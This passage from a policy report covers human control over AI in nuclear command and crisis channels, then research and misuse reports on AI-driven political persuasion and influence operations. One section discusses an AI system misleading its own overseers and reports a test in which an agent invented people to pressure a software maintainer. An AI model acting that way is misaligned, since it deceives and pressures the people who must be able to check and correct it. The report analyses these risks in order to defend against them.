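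American policy has gone further than the Lima text in one respect, by covering the advice a president receives. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human involved in actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. A 2023 bill by Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey would have prohibited autonomous AI from launching nuclear weapons. Congress did not pass it, but the defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a nuclear order.

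In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. More than 100 countries supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so this one mainly puts pressure on governments that have made no promise of their own.

Verification is even harder here than for autonomous weapons, because no government will let a rival inspect the software in its nuclear command system. Mistrust adds to the difficulty. CNAS reported in 2022, after conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, that neither side trusted the other on the safety of military AI. Governments could still tell one another how their procedures work, including how many people must approve a launch and which steps no software may perform. This would make a broken promise easier to recognise if evidence emerged later, though it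 would not prove compliance.

### Limits and tests for warning systems

Human control offers little protection if the person in control sees only what an AI system has selected. A more useful rule would forbid governments from treating an AI assessment as sufficient evidence of an attack. The United States already tries to confirm a missile warning with two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radar. Under the same principle, leaders would need at least one line of evidence that does not pass through the AI system. They would also see any disagreement between that evidence and the AI assessment. No treaty imposes such limits, but a country could adopt them alone, because fewer false alarms make it safer whatever its rivals do.

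Tests should include the officers as well as the software, since the danger often lies in how much people trust the software. An exercise could replay old false alarms, feed the system faulty data and record how often the officers notice the errors. Payne's results suggest running each test both with and without a deadline. Governments will keep most of the results secret, so outsiders will have little chance to judge whether a system is ready.

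### Crisis channels

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments confirmed the agreement in writing, so it has a firmer basis than the Shenzhen understanding. They also created a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

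A channel for AI incidents would resemble the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. One government could use it to warn the other that a system had escaped its control, or to ask whether an intrusion was deliberate. The government receiving a warning might suspect a lie, but it would find the warning easier to believe if it had not yet noticed any damage.

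A channel also helps only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two governments would need to agree in advance on which incidents require a call, who must take it and how quickly. They could then rehearse with invented incidents, which would reveal missing contacts and mistranslated terms without either side having to disclose anything about its weapons.

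## Persuasion and mass manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. In July, the EU's Code of Practice required signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and in September Google DeepMind added a threshold for it.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines the risk as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists the risk on the grounds that AI capable of this could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights. It particularly emphasizes long exchanges and influence that people cannot detect.

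*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company counted manipulation among the fields where its early research suggested severe risks were most likely. But it advises against very costly security for such models, because the harm would develop more slowly than in other fields and society could defend itself (Google DeepMind, April 2026).

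OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moves persuasion to the company's rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not explain which of its five criteria persuasion fails. It most likely fails the requirement that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, since opinions usually change slowly and can change back. OpenAI has since included manipulation in its compliance framework, but without the capability tiers that the other three risks have. It considers the field too new for tiers and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

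The two companies therefore disagree less than their lists suggest. Both rely heavily on defences outside the model.

### Who might manipulate whom?

People could use AI to deceive a population or turn its members against one another. For example, foreign agents could run thousands of fake accounts, or the owners of a popular chatbot could quietly change its instructions.

An AI system could also influence the people who oversee it, for example by convincing a safety team that a worrying test result was a mistake. The Code's phrase "high-stakes decision-makers" is broad enough to include both a minister and an engineer who can shut down a model.

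Not all persuasion is harmful. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from manipulation, which exploits emotional or mental weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. For example, an AI could give someone facts for a sound medical decision, or it could use fear to push them into a bad one.

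This distinction combines the method with the result, so some cases fit neither definition. A false story that frightens a smoker into quitting uses a bad method but has a good result. A chatbot that makes 20 relevant claims, five of them wrong, is also hard to classify, and the largest experiment on political persuasion found that persuasive chatbots often do this.

### Chatbots that argue about politics

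*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots built on 19 models tried to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

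Conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which weakens the case for the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their personal data. Training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the researchers would expect from using 100 times as much computing power.

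More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, because telling a model to invent information produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion. Models may make more mistakes when they have to produce many facts quickly.

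*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models from four companies and tested chatbots against short videos of human advocates. Claude models tended to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### From opinions to actions

Persuading people to change their answers in a survey may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

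Instructing the model to use facts changed opinions most but had the least effect on whether people signed a petition. Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, whereas opinions changed mainly among those who did not. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already support a cause. However, signing a petition takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could persuade someone to take a serious risk.

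King reports nine Google DeepMind studies of other kinds of decision, in which models were told to manipulate people. The studies had more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) says the experiments covered finance and public policy as well as health, and used real stakes to measure behaviour. According to King, the models were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. King cautions that laboratory results do not necessarily predict what people do elsewhere.

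### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler attempt to influence them.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a specially built assistant. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some people from the other groups had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

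The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical referendum, the campaign would shift the vote by about one percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the conversation would shift it by 21 points.

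One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Only 60% of the group encountered an argument about basic income, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The arguments were also short, and people whose conversations gave the assistant more chances to make them were no more persuaded. Participants found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

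The comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some participants had last heard the hidden argument weeks before. But even among participants with whom the assistant had a chance to raise the argument in the final 24 hours, the hidden campaign had less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The researchers also kept the assistant restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might achieve a larger effect. A hidden campaign would probably persuade fewer people on a more divisive issue.

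### What nine influence operations achieved

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, the source of several cases cited earlier, describes nine influence operations. Those behind them included state media staff, commercial firms and an exiled opposition movement. Anthropic rated the spread of eight of the operations on a six-level scale, placing one at the lowest level, three at the second, three at the third and one at the fourth.

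The fourth-level operation supplied pro-Russian material to a radio station in the Central African Republic that already had listeners and broadcast the material every day. By contrast, a French advertising agency used Claude to cheaply produce at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages for about 70 fake news websites, and most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest.

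Another operation, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, targeted influential people. Its operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. Anthropic could not confirm that this material reached its intended audience.

The operation most like the persuasion experiments had a small reach. People linked to an Iranian exile group had an AI agent study about 8,400 messages by a real activist, then impersonate him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that AI was involved. Unlike a chatbot in a survey, such an agent can draw on the trust people have in a friend.

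These findings don't show how many people changed their minds, because the scale measures only how far content spread. Anthropic also can't follow an operation once the material leaves its platform, and it stopped several operations before they had built an audience. The evidence so far shows that these operations produce a lot of content cheaply but mostly reach few people, and their effects on opinion are unknown.

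### Could changed opinions lead to catastrophe?

The main obstacle for most campaigns is getting people's attention. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

Suppose a country has ten million voters, 1% of them have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot, and a tenth of those people change their vote. That is 10,000 votes, or 0.1% of the electorate. This could decide a very close election, but the effects would largely cancel out if the rival campaign did the same. The experiments did not include a rival chatbot, and they paid people to take part.

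If mass manipulation caused a catastrophe, in the sense of thousands of deaths, it would probably do so through mass violence, a coup or a breakdown of public order, since a lost election does not usually lead to deaths on that scale. In 1994, a Rwandan radio station urged its listeners to kill Tutsi, and at least half a million people died in the genocide. Researchers still disagree about how many of the killings the broadcasts caused, and the killers also had weapons, militias and the support of officials. Propaganda is most dangerous when people are already prepared to act on it, so the petition results are more relevant here than the larger literature on opinions.

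Long, personal contact with AI might be more persuasive than anything yet tested. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for years may trust it more than a political advert or even a friend. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that their assistant's effect grew over eight weeks, though it was a new product that people used mainly for practical tasks. Their result is a good reason to doubt that occasional hints can transform a country's politics, but it is weaker evidence about a companion that many people rely on emotionally and that discusses politics openly.

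### Could an AI system persuade its overseers?

Overseers are paid to read what a model writes, so scarce attention does not protect them from persuasion. An AI system would also need to persuade only a few people, perhaps about one decision. If those people already want to release a model on schedule, the system may only have to encourage them, much as the chatbots were best at getting supporters to sign.

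There is some evidence that models will try to pressure people. In AISI's July tests, for example, an agent invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, though the attempt failed. Safety staff should be harder to fool than the public, since they expect deception and can check a model's claims against records of its actions. The persuasion experiments did not test such people, so the danger has been argued for but not measured.

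Checks by several people help only if they are independent. If a model has a 10% chance of misleading each of two reviewers, and those chances are independent, it has a 1% chance of misleading both. If both rely on the same model-written summary, the chance could be close to 10%. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring reviewers to use evidence the model did not select or summarise, and by giving the final decision to someone who doesn't work with the model every day.

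### Monitoring, audits and tests

An AI company can sometimes see an influence operation while its operators are still building it, whereas a social network usually sees only the finished posts. Sharing information therefore helps. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operation from OpenAI, and of the one in the Central African Republic from a group that investigates Russian activity.

Banning accounts is less effective against persistent operators. One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake news used 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Operators can also run open-weight models, which no company monitors. In the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If operators use open models, social networks would have to look for fake accounts and coordinated posting, whichever model wrote the text.

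Velez and colleagues propose independent audits to catch companies that steer their own chatbots. An auditor could ask the same questions at regular intervals and look for a political shift in the answers. The auditor would have to pose as users with different opinions, because an assistant like the one in the experiment argues in opposite directions depending on what each user believes.

Tests before release can show whether new training has made a model much more persuasive or less accurate, as the two versions of GPT-4o illustrate, though OpenAI is right that they cannot show how far a campaign will spread. These tests matter most when the model's overseers are the target, because monitoring after release does not help much if the model has already misled the people doing it.

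### Labels, provenance marks and free speech

A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or make a sale. The EU's AI Act has a broader rule that people must be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Such rules would forbid the impersonation of the Iranian activist, but the people behind it would have been very unlikely to comply.

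Telling people that they are talking to an AI also doesn't remove its persuasive effect. Participants in the open conversations about basic income knew they were talking to a chatbot and could tell that it was trying to persuade them, but it changed many of their minds. The main case for disclosure is that people have a right to know who or what is addressing them.

Provenance marks record where a picture, video or text came from. Some are hidden patterns that an AI model adds to its output, and others are digitally signed records attached to a file. They can help a newspaper prove that a photograph is genuine, but a deceiver can remove them, so a missing mark proves little. Anthropic found operators who deleted identifying data and asked Claude to make its text sound less automated. Content can also be false even when its mark is intact.

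The AI Act also requires publishers to label AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The exemption protects ordinary journalism, but it could also cover state propaganda that an editor has reviewed, like much of the Russian material in Anthropic's report.

Free-speech objections are strongest against rules that ban content. In 1995, the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and in 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. A label that reveals only that the speaker is a machine is easier to defend, because the person behind it can remain anonymous. But a broad labeling requirement could burden people who use AI to translate or polish their own opinions.

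A ban on persuasive AI would also block beneficial uses. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Officials with the power to decide what counts as manipulation could also use that power against their critics. The Turkish company behind an operation in Malaysia presented its network of about 1,000 fake accounts as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. Rules against fake identities and hidden sponsors are safer than rules against opinions, because investigators can enforce them without deciding who is right.
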